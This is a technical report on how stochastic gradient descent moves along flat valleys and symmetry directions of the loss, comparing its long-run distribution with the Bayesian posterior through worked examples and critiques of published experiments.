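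Taking δ to zero can give a misleading picture of plain SGD. In a straight valley with a wall at each end, any added noise eventually spreads the parameters evenly over the floor. As δ goes to zero, the steady state remains evenly spread, but the time to reach it grows to infinity. With δ exactly zero and no noise along the floor, SGD never moves along the valley, so each starting position along it has its own steady state. Barbieri and colleagues caution that the steady state may not be unique when the noise is degenerate. As far as they know, nobody has proved convergence to a steady state for degenerate noise and a non-quadratic loss.

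## Rescaling symmetry as an exact test case

There is no general proof that SGD converges when its noise is degenerate, but the two-weight network is simple enough that we can settle the question for it. The rescaling symmetry of its loss gives an exact equation for SGD's position along the valley at any value of the loss.

Rescaling the weights from (u, w) to (au, w/a) leaves the loss on every example unchanged. Every single-example gradient is therefore orthogonal to the symmetry direction (u, −w), both on and off the valley floor.

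### One quantity under three dynamics

Q = u² − w² measures position along the valley. On the curve uw = 1, it is 0 at (1, 1) and 3.75 at (2, 0.5). Its gradient, 2(u, −w), points in the symmetry direction, so gradient flow (gradient descent with infinitesimal steps) never changes Q.

An SGD step has a finite length and always goes along (w, u). If it moves the weights to (u + ξw, w + ξu), then

Q_new = (u + ξw)² − (w + ξu)² = (1 − ξ²)Q.

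The terms linear in ξ cancel, so the step changes Q by exactly −ξ²Q, whatever the sign of ξ. The curves of constant Q are hyperbolas, and (w, u) is tangent to them. A small straight step along the tangent moves off the hyperbola to a point where Q is closer to zero.

Here ξ is −η times the minibatch average of gᵢ = (uwxᵢ − yᵢ)xᵢ, the slope of the loss with respect to the product uw. On the valley floor, this average has mean zero and variance σ²m/B. The mean of ξ² is thus η²σ²m/B per step, and since one step takes a time η,

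dQ/dt = −(η/B)σ²m Q.

The drift formula based on the trace of the Hessian gives the same rate. Away from the floor, the slopes gᵢ vary more and their average is no longer zero, so Q decays slightly faster.

With η = 0.01, B = 10 and σ² = m = 1, and starting from u = 2 and w = 0.5, Q falls from 3.75 to about 1.38 after 100,000 steps. The weights are then near (1.38, 0.72) and moving toward (1, 1). The values of ξ² are random, but their sum over so many steps is nearly the same in every run. With normally distributed inputs, separate runs differ in Q by only about half a percent.

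For Langevin dynamics, Itô's lemma gives

dQ = √(8T)(u dW₁ − w dW₂).

The noise raises the averages of u² and w² equally, so Q has no drift, but its variance grows at the rate 8T(u² + w²). The entropic drift towards flatter points would by itself lower the average of Q, but an even spread in distance along the curve raises it by exactly the same amount, because Q grows faster than that distance.

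| Dynamics from (2, 0.5) | Q after a time of 1,000 | Long run |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient flow | 3.75 | 3.75 |
| Langevin, T = 0.0005 | mean 3.75, standard deviation about 4.3 | spreads without limit |
| SGD, η = 0.01, B = 10 | 1.38, nearly the same in every run | 0 |

Ziyin, Li and Ueda (2025), in *Noise Balance and Stationary Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, ran this comparison with normally distributed inputs and labels equal to the input plus noise. Q stayed constant under gradient descent, spread without limit under isotropic noise and decayed to zero under SGD. After 500 steps, SGD had reached a steady distribution whose largest fluctuations were across the valley, while the runs with isotropic noise were still spreading along it.

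### The law of balance

Ziyin, Li and Ueda generalise the decay of Q to any model in which u and w are vectors of weights and the loss on every example is the same at (u, w) and (au, w/a). Other parameters may be present too. In the continuous-time equation, their law of balance is

d(|u|² − |w|²)/dt = −(η/B)(uᵀC₁u − wᵀC₂w).

The matrices C₁ and C₂ come from the matrix A of slopes of one example's loss with respect to the products of weights, Aₖᵢ = ∂ℓ/∂(uᵢwₖ). With E for the average over examples,

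C₁ = E[AᵀA] − E[Aᵀ]E[A] and C₂ = E[AAᵀ] − E[A]E[Aᵀ].

By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to w is Au, so its total variance is uᵀC₁u. Likewise, the total variance of the gradient with respect to u is wᵀC₂w. Random steps tend to lengthen both weight vectors, but they lengthen the one with the noisier gradient more. The process stops when both gradients are equally noisy.

If the noise does not vanish, there is exactly one such point along each symmetry direction. To reach it from (u, w), multiply u by a and divide w by a, where

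a⁴ = wᵀC₂w / uᵀC₁u.

In the two-weight network, C₁ and C₂ both equal the variance of gᵢ. Starting from (2, 0.5), this gives a⁴ = 1/16, so a = ½ and the balanced point is (1, 1).

For vectors, equal noise does not necessarily imply equal norms. Ziyin, Li and Ueda trained a ReLU network with 20 inputs, 200 hidden units and 20 outputs to reproduce its input, with unit-variance noise in the labels. The norms of the two layers became roughly equal, but the two noise terms balanced more precisely. They also prove that C₁ and C₂ have full rank for every hidden unit that is active on some inputs, provided that the label noise is independent across all outputs and the inputs vary in every direction.

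### How long balancing takes

The exact one-step calculation also has a version for ReLU networks. For a hidden unit with incoming weights w and a single outgoing weight u, *SGD Selects Initialization-Dependent Representation in Overparameterized ReLU Networks* (2026) proves that each step changes u² − |w|² by exactly

η²(ĝᵤ² − |ĝ_w|²),

where ĝᵤ and ĝ_w are the minibatch gradients with respect to u and w. This holds for every possible minibatch. The paper uses it to show that the imbalance changes slowly enough to leave its analysis of training intact.

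That result seems to conflict with *Parameter Symmetry and Noise Equilibrium of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Ziyin, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which concludes that SGD reaches solutions that do not depend on the initialization. The difference is largely due to timescale, since balancing takes on the order of B/η² steps and descent to the floor takes on the order of 1/η. In *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*, SGD made unbalanced networks of two and four layers more balanced, but never as balanced as networks that started balanced. The imbalance shrank mostly relative to the size of the weights, which were growing, and less in absolute terms.

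Gradient descent on the full dataset obeys the same identity, so with finite steps it also brings Q slightly closer to zero. But the average gradient is zero at the floor of the loss, so Q stops shrinking there. This explains why Ziyin, Wang and colleagues find balanced points much easier to reach with SGD, even though their theorem extends to discrete gradient descent.

### Does the unbounded valley rule out a Bayesian account?

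Ziyin, Li and Ueda argue that SGD approximates a Bayesian posterior poorly when a model has symmetries. One of their reasons is that the Gibbs distribution, the equilibrium of Langevin dynamics, is uniform over all values of u² − w², so its integral is infinite.

To check this, use the coordinates p = uw and θ = log u, for positive u. A small area du dw equals dp dθ exactly, and the loss depends only on p. The Gibbs distribution is therefore uniform in log u, but not in Q. On the curve uw = c, its density in Q is proportional to

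1/√(Q² + 4c²).

With c = 1, the density at Q = 3.75 is 0.47 times the density at Q = 0. The density per unit length also varies, because the transverse curvature does. The conclusion about the total still holds, because the density falls only as 1/|Q| and its integral diverges logarithmically.

A prior removes the divergence. If u and w have independent normal priors with a standard deviation of 10, for example, the posterior is proper. With c = 1 and plentiful data, only about 4% of the posterior probability on the branch with positive weights lies between u = 0.9 and u = 1.1, whereas SGD ends near u = 1 from any starting point on that branch. They would also disagree if the valley were long but finite.

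Ziyin, Li and Ueda also point out that SGD's final distribution lies on a set of zero volume, the line u = w in this example, so its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the posterior is infinite. This is correct, but the divergence is a poor measure of how much the two distributions disagree. It would be infinite for any distribution on that line, even if the posterior were concentrated in a very thin strip around it. If the starting points vary, the divergence can also be finite after any finite training time, because Q approaches zero without reaching it. The share of posterior probability near SGD's endpoint is more informative.

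The symmetry also shows that SGD leaves out the part of the Bayesian volume that comes from the length of the valley uw = c. If u and w are positive and at most R, the range of log u on this curve has length log(R²/c). For R = 10, this is 4.6 at c = 1 and 9.2 at c = 0.01. A flat prior on the weights therefore gives twice as much density to functions near c = 0.01 as to functions near c = 1, only because more settings of the weights produce them. SGD's motion depends on the local slopes and noise, so the distance to the far end of the valley does not affect it.

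### Noise equilibria for other symmetries

Ziyin, Wang and colleagues extend the argument to what they call exponential symmetries. Under such a symmetry, a small transformation moves the full list of parameters w by a small multiple of Aw, where A is now a fixed symmetric matrix. Gradient flow conserves Q = wᵀAw. In the notation used here, SGD changes it at the rate

dQ/dt = (η/B) tr(CA).

Noise along eigenvectors of A with positive eigenvalues raises Q, and noise along those with negative eigenvalues lowers it. The random term is zero because every single-example gradient is orthogonal to Aw. For the two-weight network, A has 1 and −1 on its diagonal, and the formula reduces to the exponential decay of Q.

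A noise equilibrium is a point where this rate is zero. Ziyin, Wang and colleagues prove that each symmetry direction has exactly one, unless the rate is zero along the whole direction, and that SGD moves towards it. But the equilibrium can lie at infinity. Normalization layers, which bring a layer's activations to a standard size, often make the loss independent of the overall scale of the preceding weights. In that case A is the identity matrix, tr(CA) is never negative, and the noise can only make the weights grow.

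Weight decay, which shrinks the weights by a small fraction γ at each step, gives these weights a finite size. The gradient is orthogonal to the weights, so Pythagoras' theorem applies to each step. *Finite-step statistical mechanics of scale-invariant learning* (2026) derives the stationary balance

(2γ − γ²) × mean of |w|² = η² × mean of |ĝ|²,

where ĝ is the minibatch gradient. The size of the weights thus depends on the noise as well as the strength of the decay.

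Two adjacent layers of a linear network have a larger symmetry. If their product is UW, inserting any invertible matrix and its inverse between them changes nothing. At the best fit, with label noise independent of the inputs, Ziyin, Wang and colleagues find an equilibrium when

W Σₓ Wᵀ / tr Σₓ = Uᵀ Σ_ε U / tr Σ_ε.

Here Σₓ is the second-moment matrix of the inputs and Σ_ε is that of the label noise. The condition fixes how the layers align as well as their relative size. For deep linear networks that reproduce their input, *Learning the identity* (2026) obtains the related condition that adjacent layers have equal expected squared gradient norms.

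If the label noise is equally strong in every output, the relative scale of U and W that satisfies the condition also minimises the trace of the Hessian, so the equilibrium is the flattest point. If some outputs are noisier than others, C is no longer proportional to H, and the equilibrium can differ from the flattest point. Ziyin, Wang and colleagues accordingly find that SGD makes the solution sharper on some datasets and flatter on others. They also reject Ziyin, Li and Ueda's suggestion that SGD noise is generally equivalent to weight decay. Both shrink Q in the two-weight network, but weight decay pushes the norms towards equality even where the noise does not.

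### A valley without a finite equilibrium

*Broken scale symmetries in undercomplete linear autoencoders* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) gives an example in which SGD keeps moving in one direction. The autoencoder computes WUx, where the encoder U compresses the input x into fewer numbers and the decoder W uses them to reconstruct an approximation of x. At the best fit, the network reproduces the directions in which the inputs vary most and discards the rest.

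The reconstruction error on any input then lies entirely in the discarded directions. The decoder cannot produce these directions, so the gradient with respect to U is zero for every example. The gradient with respect to W is not zero, so each step adds a positive semidefinite matrix to WᵀW − UUᵀ. The decoder grows and the encoder shrinks, although the network's output stays the same.

The growth ends only when the curvature becomes too large for the learning rate η. In the simulations, the scales levelled off where η times the destabilizing curvatures was about 2, the stability limit of ordinary gradient descent. The trace of the Hessian is smallest at a finite scale, so this drift can carry SGD past that scale.

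For small learning rates, the drift may be too slow to matter. Consider one hidden unit, with variance one in the retained direction and total variance one in the discarded directions. Their equation for the scale s = WᵀW gives growth of about η²/(Bs) per step once s is large. Reaching s = 2/η then takes about 2B/η⁴ steps, which is 20,000 for η = 0.1 and B = 1 but two billion for η = 0.01 and B = 10.

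### SGD contracts where the posterior spreads

The following example is this report's own calculation. A model has three weights, x, y and z, and two outputs, zx and zy. The correct outputs are zero, and each label has a fresh, independent error of variance σ² at every draw. With ρ² = x² + y², the average loss is

L = ½z²ρ² + σ².

The plane z = 0 is a valley of minimal loss. The line x = y = 0 also has minimal loss, but away from the origin its share of the posterior vanishes as the amount of data grows. The curvature perpendicular to the plane is ρ², where ρ is the distance from the origin, so the posterior density per unit area is proportional to 1/ρ. A ring of radius ρ has circumference 2πρ, which cancels the factor of 1/ρ, so the posterior is uniform in ρ up to the prior's cutoff. Langevin dynamics reproduces this distribution because the entropic drift towards the origin exactly cancels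 the tendency of diffusion in a plane to increase ρ.

Under SGD, the gradient noise in z has variance σ²ρ² and the curvature is also ρ², so z settles to a variance of ησ²/(2B) at any distance from the origin. The loss then pulls x and y inwards at the rate z². Noise also acts on x and y when z is not zero, but random steps of this kind in a plane leave the average of log ρ unchanged. By Itô's lemma, the average rate of change is exactly

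d(log ρ)/dt = −z².

Replacing z² by its average shows that x² + y² shrinks at the rate ησ²/B.

With η = 0.01, B = 10 and σ² = 1, SGD takes about 690,000 steps to go from ρ = 1 to ρ = √(η/B) ≈ 0.03. At that distance, z no longer settles faster than x and y move, so the exponential shrinking slows, although the average of log ρ continues to fall. If the prior is cut off at ρ = 10, only about 0.3% of the posterior probability lies within this distance of the origin.

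SGD goes to the origin because the noise balances there. On the plane, the gradients with respect to x and y have no noise, while the gradient with respect to z has noise of variance σ²ρ², which is zero only at ρ = 0. Greater singularity does not explain this behavior, since the learning coefficient is ½ and the multiplicity is 1 at every point of the plane, including the origin. All points on the plane give the same outputs, so in this example SGD and the posterior differ in the weights but not in the predictions.

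Predictions can differ when noise draws SGD to a point with higher loss. *Stochastic collapse AND (explainable AI/neuro OR beating power laws)* (Ganguli, 2023) describes sets of parameters that SGD can never leave because no example's gradient points out of them. In networks whose activation function is zero at zero, one such set contains the parameters for which a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights are all zero. Noise can draw SGD to such a set even when the average gradient points away from it, if the noise grows quickly enough with distance from the set.

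The origin of the two-weight network is such a point. Near it, with u = w, the average slope makes log u grow at the rate mc, while the noise lowers it at the rate η/(2B) times the variance of input times label. The noise wins if

η/B > 2mc / (variance of input times label).

Ziyin, Li and Ueda derive the corresponding threshold for their loss, above which SGD ends with both weights at zero and the network outputs zero for every input. For c = m = 1, normally distributed inputs and label noise of variance 100, the threshold is about 0.02. SGD ends at the origin even though the loss there is ½ higher than on the valley floor and the posterior probability near the origin vanishes exponentially as the amount of data grows.

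## Small experiments comparing SGD with the Bayesian posterior

Simulations with one or two parameters can test this disagreement between SGD and the posterior, because both distributions can be computed. The most direct attempt is *Degeneracies are sticky for SGD* (June 2024), in which Guillaume Corlouer and a co-author ran SGD on losses with minima of different degeneracy to see whether the runs end up where the posterior concentrates.

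Each of their models outputs Q(w)x, where Q is a polynomial in the parameters. The inputs x are standard normal, and the labels are standard normal noise, so the correct output is zero. The average loss is ½Q² plus a constant, which the post shortens to Q². The gradient on one example is (Qx² − xy)∇Q, so the noise covariance is

C(w) = (1 + 2Q²) ∇Q∇Qᵀ.

At every point, the noise acts only along ∇Q, and it vanishes where ∇Q does.

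### A line with noise across it

The first two-parameter loss is (w₁² + w₂²)²w₁², so Q = w₁(w₁² + w₂²). The loss is zero on the whole line w₁ = 0 and flattest at the origin. Corlouer and his co-author started 1,000 trajectories at random and ran them for 5,000 steps. The trajectories zigzagged across the line and moved slowly along it towards the origin, but did not reach it.

On the line, ∇Q = (w₂², 0), so the noise pushes w₁ away from zero and leaves w₂ alone. Once w₁ is not zero, the loss slopes towards the origin. This is the drift along a bent valley from two sections ago, with curvature h = w₂⁴ across the line. Since w₁ has a variance of η/2B at any curvature, the drift is

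dw₂/dt = −(η/B)w₂³.

The trajectories move much more slowly as they approach the origin. With η = 0.01 and B = 20, 5,000 steps take w₂ from 2 to about 1.8, but from 1 only to 0.98. Starting from 1, w₂ takes 300,000 steps to halve and about ten million to reach 0.1.

The post conjectures that SGD would concentrate at the origin after infinite time. The drift formula fails within about √(η/B) = 0.02 of the origin, because w₁ no longer settles faster than w₂ moves. Within that distance, the noise dominates. Averaging its effect over all directions shows that log r, where r is the distance from the origin, falls at a mean rate of about (η/3B)r². The conjecture is therefore plausible for small learning rates, though the approach keeps slowing as r shrinks.

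The experiment also shows an exception to the post's conclusion that SGD cannot move along degenerate directions. The direction w₂ is degenerate everywhere on this line, but SGD still moves along it. This movement requires only noise across the line and curvature that changes along the line.

### A line without noise

The second loss is (w₁² + w₂²)²w₁⁴, so Q = w₁²(w₁² + w₂²). Q is again zero on the line w₁ = 0, but now ∇Q is zero there too, so every minibatch gradient vanishes everywhere on the line. With 1,000 trajectories, B = 20 and η = 0.01, SGD approached the line and then stopped. Each trajectory's distance from the origin stayed constant, and after 5,000 steps the trajectories were still spread broadly along the line.

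There is noise beside the line, but its strength across the line is proportional to w₁. As in the model with output w²x, this noise lowers log |w₁| on average, so it helps bring the parameters onto the line and cannot keep them off it. *Stochastic Collapse* (2023) also reports such attractive sets in trained networks.

Every step, noisy or not, points along ∇Q. The curves that follow ∇Q can be calculated exactly, and one that starts at (w₁, w₂) meets the line at a distance

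w₂²/√(w₁² + w₂²)

from the origin. From (1, 1) this is 0.71. For small steps, only a trajectory that starts with w₂ = 0 heads for the origin itself. The post allows that trajectories slightly off the line might eventually escape towards the origin, but the formula suggests that they would not. Near w₂ = 1, a trajectory is still about 0.07 from the line after 5,000 steps, yet it will move only another 0.0025 or so along it.

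Corlouer and his co-author found that SGD got stuck in the same way when they added momentum. This is consistent with Mandt and colleagues' result that, in a quadratic bowl, momentum changes the overall size of SGD's fluctuations but not their shape. Momentum accumulates past gradients, so it cannot move the parameters in a direction in which none of those gradients has a component.

### Two minima separated by a barrier

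The one-parameter loss (w − w₀)⁶(w + w₀)⁴ has minima at −w₀ and w₀. It rises as the fourth power of the distance from −w₀ and as the sixth power of the distance from w₀, so w₀ is more degenerate. No trajectory that started in the basin of −w₀ crossed to w₀, with or without momentum. Near −w₀, Q is about −8w₀³s², where s is the distance from the minimum, so the noise shrinks in proportion to s and dies out as SGD settles into the minimum.

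This result does not distinguish SGD from Langevin dynamics, which would also stay in the same minimum. For w₀ = 1, the barrier between the minima is 0.61 high, and at T = 1/5,000 the time Langevin dynamics needs to cross it contains a factor of about e³⁰⁰⁰. The posterior can divide its probability between the two minima only because it is calculated from a formula on both sides of the barrier, without having to cross it.

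In a companion experiment, SGD did cross a barrier. The loss was (w + w₀)²(w − w₀)⁴ with w₀ = 1.8, which has a quadratic minimum at −w₀ and a degenerate one at w₀. Nearly all of the 10,000 trajectories run with η = 0.01 and B = 20 were at the degenerate minimum within 500 steps. Corlouer and his co-author describe this as consistent with the Bayesian prediction and attribute the escapes to rare minibatches that move SGD far from the minimum.

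The post's parameter sweep suggests a simpler cause of the escapes, that gradient descent was unstable at the minimum it left. Escapes required w₀ above about 1.6, and they depended strongly on the learning rate but only weakly on the batch size. The gradient printed in the post gives a curvature of 32w₀⁴ at −w₀. Gradient descent becomes unstable where the learning rate times the curvature exceeds 2, which for η = 0.01 means w₀ above 1.58. At w₀ = 1.8 the product is 3.4, so SGD would leave this minimum even without noise. Instability also explains why sharper minima were easier to leave despite their higher barriers, which the post calls counterintuitive. A degenerate minimum has zero curvature and is stable at any learning rate, so trajectories accumulate there whether or not SGD resembles a Bayesian sampler.

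### Where the posterior puts its weight

The post compares these outcomes with the prediction that the posterior concentrates at the most degenerate point. The degree of concentration depends on the learning coefficient λ and the multiplicity m, which are the exponents in the volume law. For a loss w₁^(2k₁)w₂^(2k₂), the post gives λ as the smaller of 1/k₁ and 1/k₂. The standard value is half of that, but the difference does not affect which of two points is more degenerate.

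Neither formula applies directly at the origin of the two-parameter losses, because w₁² + w₂² is not a product of powers. Substituting w₂ = u and w₁ = uv turns the first loss into u⁶v²(1 + v²)², and the area element becomes |u| du dv. *Illustrating Watanabe’s Singular Learning Theory with a Gaussian Mixture Model*, a worked introduction by Gustav Delius, gives the rule for such products. A factor u^(2k) in the loss and |u|^h in the area element give a candidate value of (h + 1)/(2k) for λ. The smallest candidate is λ, and m is the number of factors that attain it. The values below are this report's own calculation.

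For the first loss, the candidates are 2/6 from u and 1/2 from v, so λ = 1/3 at the origin. Elsewhere on the line, λ = 1/2. The second loss becomes u⁸v⁴(1 + v²)², with candidates 2/8 and 1/4. These are equal, so λ = 1/4 at the origin, the same as elsewhere on the line. The origin differs only in having multiplicity m = 2.

*Quantifying Degeneracy in Singular Models via the Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Murfet and Wei, 2023) stresses that counting flat directions does not capture degeneracy. For the second loss, the learning coefficient λ does not distinguish the origin from the rest of the line either, because it is the same at both. The post says the origin has a higher coefficient and is therefore more degenerate, but a more degenerate point would have a lower one.

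For finite data, we use a flat prior on the square where both weights lie between −1 and 1. Away from the origin, the posterior density along the line is proportional to 1/w₂² for the first loss and to 1/|w₂| for the second. The last two columns give the posterior probability that |w₂| is below ½. This probability would be 50% if w₂ were spread evenly.

| Loss | λ and m on the line | λ and m at the origin | n = 5,000 | n = 1,000,000 |
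|---|---|---|---|---|
| (w₁² + w₂²)²w₁² | 1/2, 1 | 1/3, 1 | 83% | 93% |
| (w₁² + w₂²)²w₁⁴ | 1/4, 1 | 1/4, 2 | 64% | 73% |

For the first loss, the probability reaches 90% at about 93,000 examples. For the second, it grows only with the logarithm of n, and reaching 90% would take around 10²¹ examples.

The contrast the post draws from the second loss is therefore much weaker than it appears. SGD doesn't gather at the origin, but at any realistic sample size much of the posterior isn't near the origin either. The real difference is that the posterior's density along the line follows from the loss, whereas SGD's depends on where the trajectories started, and more steps don't remove this dependence.

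The one-parameter loss has the same weakness. Its minima have λ = 1/4 and λ = 1/6, and for w₀ = 1 the posterior odds in favour of the more degenerate one are about 1.7 × n^(1/12). The odds are 3.5 to 1 at n = 5,000 and 5.4 to 1 at n = 1,000,000, and doubling them takes 4,096 times as much data.

A run of Langevin dynamics from the same starting points would have been a useful control. After 5,000 steps of size 0.01 at T = 1/5,000, a parameter diffusing along the line would have spread by only about 0.14. Its distribution would still resemble the starting one, so a mismatch with the posterior at that stage is weak evidence about the shape of the noise. The constant distances from the origin are better evidence, because under Langevin dynamics they would fluctuate by about 0.14.

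### A mixture model with two parameters

The polynomial models make the noise easy to calculate, but their minima are artificial. Delius's *Stochastic Gradient Descent Distribution versus Posterior* instead uses a standard statistical model in which a fraction a of the observations come from a normal distribution with mean b and the rest from one with mean zero, both with variance one. The 200 observations were drawn with a = 0.5 and b = 0.3. SGD ran for 300,000 steps with B = 10 and η = 0.1, chosen so that η/2B equals 1/n, or 0.005.

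The model is singular where a or b is zero, since the other parameter then has no effect. The true parameters are close to that set but not on it, so with unlimited data the model would behave as a regular one with λ = 1. In a run of the same model with only 100 observations, Delius obtained a complexity penalty corresponding to λ = 0.73, between the singular value of ½ and the regular value of 1.

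| | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum-likelihood estimate | 0.485 | 0.144 |
| Mean of SGD | 0.308 | 0.200 |
| Posterior mean | 0.342 | 0.238 |

SGD's mean is 0.19 from the maximum-likelihood estimate but only 0.05 from the posterior mean, which seems to favour the Bayesian account, but the spread around the mean does not support it. Delius measured the covariance of the SGD trajectory, compared it with the quadratic approximation's prediction, and concluded that the predicted variances were about ten times too large.

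Most of that discrepancy arises because the page's predicted covariance, H⁻¹C/(2B), omits the learning rate, which is a factor in the formula it is based on, from Mandt and colleagues. Multiplying the prediction by η = 0.1 gives the corrected rows below. Angles are measured from the a-axis.

| | Smaller variance | Larger variance | Angle of the larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured | 0.0005 | 0.0045 | 57° |
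| Predicted at the maximum-likelihood estimate, as printed | 0.0040 | 0.0524 | 179° |
| The same with η restored | 0.0004 | 0.0052 | 179° |
| Predicted at SGD's mean, with η restored | 0.0015 | 0.0040 | 28° |

At the maximum-likelihood estimate, the corrected variances are within about 25% of the measured ones, but the orientation is still wrong. Much of the orientation error comes from how the page computes the covariance. The expression ηH⁻¹C/(2B) solves HΣ + ΣH = (η/B)C only if H and C have the same principal directions. Otherwise it isn't symmetric and can't be a covariance, but the code still passes it to a routine that assumes symmetry and reads only half of the entries. Because the mixture density is linear in a, the first column of H⁻¹C is exactly (1, 0) at any maximum inside the allowed range, so the routine returns the a-axis whatever the data are.

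The close match in the variances is therefore partly luck. Solving the equation for Σ itself, with H and C estimated from the printed output and an expansion for small b, gives variances of roughly 0.0047 and 0.0009 and an angle of about 72°. This rough estimate puts the larger variance in nearly the right direction.

### The two-weight network in disguise

For small b, the density of the mixture is approximately the standard normal density multiplied by 1 + abx. This approximation depends only on the product ab, just as the two-weight network depends only on uw. Every example's gradient is therefore nearly a multiple of (b, a), which points across the valley ab = constant. At SGD's mean, this direction is 57.0° from the a-axis, close to the measured 57.1°. At the maximum-likelihood estimate, the direction is 73° from the axis, so a prediction made there gets the orientation wrong even when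 the equation is solved correctly.

SGD's variance is larger across the valley, where it is 0.0045, close to the value η/2B = 0.005 that theory gives for any curved direction. Along the valley it is about nine times smaller. The posterior is widest along the valley, because 200 observations hardly constrain the parameters there. The page's own measurements therefore show that SGD spreads too little along the flat direction, although the page attributes the mismatch to SGD diffusing too widely along such directions.

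The same comparison explains why SGD's mean moved. In the two-weight network, SGD drifts along the valley until the weights are equal. Here a² − b² is 0.21 at the maximum-likelihood estimate and 0.05 at SGD's mean, so SGD moved most of the way to a = b. It stops short because the data still make the loss slope slightly along the valley. The drift towards a = b predicts both the fall in a and the rise in b, and it would reverse if b were larger than a. Delius instead describes the shift as a pull towards the singular set a = 0.

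The size of the shift is less certain, because the printed maximum-likelihood estimate may not be the true maximum. At a maximum, the larger variance printed for that point would be 1/(2B) = 0.05, but it is 0.0524. The estimate comes from 100,000 gradient descent steps of size 0.001, a total time of 100. The curvature along the valley is around 0.0015, so gradient descent needs a time of several hundred to settle there.

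### Equal variances are not a Gibbs distribution

The page also makes a theoretical mistake that affects its regular example. It argues that SGD has the same variance in every direction when C = H, and then that the stationary distribution is approximately exp(−L/T) with T = η/2B. These claims are incompatible unless all curvatures are equal, because exp(−L/T) has variance T/h in a direction of curvature h.

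The regular example fits a normal distribution to 200 observations by adjusting its mean and the logarithm of its standard deviation. The curvatures are about 1 and 2, so the posterior variances are 0.005 and 0.0025. SGD at η = 0.1 should have a variance of about 0.005 in both directions, which matches the posterior for the mean but is twice the posterior variance for the log standard deviation. Delius calls the agreement excellent based on plots, where a twofold difference in variance is easy to miss. The agreement depends on the curvatures being close to one, as well as on the model being regular.

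For this example, the best single learning rate under the rule of Mandt and colleagues is 0.067. It gives a variance of 0.0033 in both directions, which is a compromise between the two correct values. Their covariance formula is more successful at describing SGD itself. In a linear regression on wine-quality data, its predicted covariance closely matched the measured one.

### How far one or two parameters can go

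The second polynomial loss is a counterexample to the claim that SGD always becomes independent of its starting point, so theorems about SGD's long-run distribution need careful conditions. Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2026), in *Almost Bayesian*, argue that with reasonable settings, if SGD has a local steady state, that state is effectively a tempered Bayesian posterior (a posterior at a different temperature). Every point on the noiseless line is its own steady state, so a result about one local steady state does not determine how SGD is distributed along the line.

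We cannot tell from small models how often each case occurs in a network. The noise vanishes altogether, as it does on the second line, only if no parameter has a first-order effect on any output. This is unlikely in a trained network with useful outputs, although it may be true of a group of parameters, such as the weights into and out of an inactive neuron. Some directions across the valley will usually be noisy, so the first line, with its slow drift and hardly any spreading, is the better analogy.

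One-parameter models also exaggerate trapping. In one dimension, SGD has to cross the barrier to move between two minima, while in a network with millions of parameters it may have a path around the barrier. Corlouer and his co-author add that their models are linear in the input and use synthetic normal data, and that developers do not usually train large language models to convergence. The critical points of large language models tend to be saddle points rather than minima, so their training may never reach the stationary distributions compared here.

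## What has been measured in neural networks

In a trained network, researchers have to measure both the noise and the motion of the parameters, whereas in a small model a formula gives the noise at every point. Most of them sort directions by the curvature h of the loss rather than by their effect on the predictions, so their results apply to null directions only to the extent that low curvature identifies those directions.

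### Noise falls faster than curvature

The earlier calculations of SGD's spread assumed C = H, which makes noise variance proportional to curvature. Zhang and colleagues tested this proportionality in small fully connected and convolutional networks trained with plain SGD on handwritten digits and photographs. In each network they took one layer of about 2,500 weights, found the 200 to 1,500 directions of highest curvature, and compared curvature with noise variance along each. The noise variance closely followed a power of the curvature. The table gives the range of exponents for tasks with three, six and ten classes.

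| Network and data | Cross-entropy loss | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, digits | 1.14 to 1.22 | 0.96 to 1.07 |
| Convolutional, digits | 1.31 to 1.38 | 0.98 to 1.03 |
| Fully connected, photographs | 1.27 to 1.51 | 1.00 to 1.12 |
| Convolutional, photographs | 1.08 to 1.10 | 1.00 to 1.04 |

Their explanation compares pairs of similar examples. Swapping one example for another of the same class changes a layer's inputs slightly, and a small change in the layer's weights would have the same effect on its output. The difference between the two gradients is therefore roughly the example's own Hessian multiplied by that change in weights. An example with curvature κ along some direction then adds κ to the average that makes up H, but κ² to the average that makes up C.

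With cross-entropy, the examples with the largest curvatures align best with the steepest directions of the average loss, so C grows faster than H. When Zhang and colleagues replaced each example's largest curvature with the mean, the cross-entropy exponents fell towards one, while the squared-error results hardly changed. They do not know why the two losses differ in this way.

They call the Fisher approximation invalid at finite weights because softmax probabilities reach one only in the limit of infinite weights. In that limit every example's gradient is zero, so the noise would vanish where the approximation became exact. Their networks trained with cross-entropy still had noise when they classified every training example correctly, because the loss stays above zero at finite weights.

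An exponent above one further reduces SGD's fluctuations along nearly flat directions. Suppose that C = h^1.5 in directions with curvature h ≤ 1. SGD's long-run variance, ηC/(2Bh), is then proportional to √h. With η = 0.01 and B = 10, the long-run standard deviation at h = 10⁻⁶ is 0.0007, compared with 0.022 if C = h. After 10,000 steps, the standard deviation is about 0.00001, compared with 0.0003 if C = h.

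Extending the fits to zero curvature (h = 0) extrapolates well beyond the data, because they leave out the tail of near-zero curvatures. A small constant amount of noise in every direction would not show up in the steep directions, but it would be the only noise at h = 0. The fits to single layers also miss the most familiar null directions, which come from rescaling ReLU units. Rescaling changes a unit's incoming and outgoing weights together, and these belong to different layers.

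Zhang and colleagues derive an upper bound on the noise that is proportional to h, which would force the noise to zero along flat directions. But the proof assumes that no example has negative curvature. Under that assumption, the average curvature along a direction can be zero only if every example's curvature there is zero, which excludes directions that are flat because positive and negative curvatures cancel. The bound also requires each example's gradient to be small relative to its curvature. The model with outputs cos w and sin w violates this requirement at w = π/4, where both examples have zero curvature but nonzero gradients.

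### Flatter directions fluctuate less

Feng and Tu reported in 2021 that late in training the weights fluctuate less in directions where the loss is flatter, according to *Weight fluctuations in (deep) linear neural networks* (Gross, Raulf and Räth, 2024). This inverse variance–flatness relation is the opposite of the relation in Langevin equilibrium, whereas C = H implies only equal variances.

The variance could be larger in sharper directions because C grows superlinearly with H, or because the flat directions have not had time to settle. Even with C = H, the variance is proportional to h in any direction that has not settled. *Why SGD is not Brownian Motion* favours the second explanation. Longer runs could separate the two, because the variance in flat directions would eventually catch up if they only needed more time.

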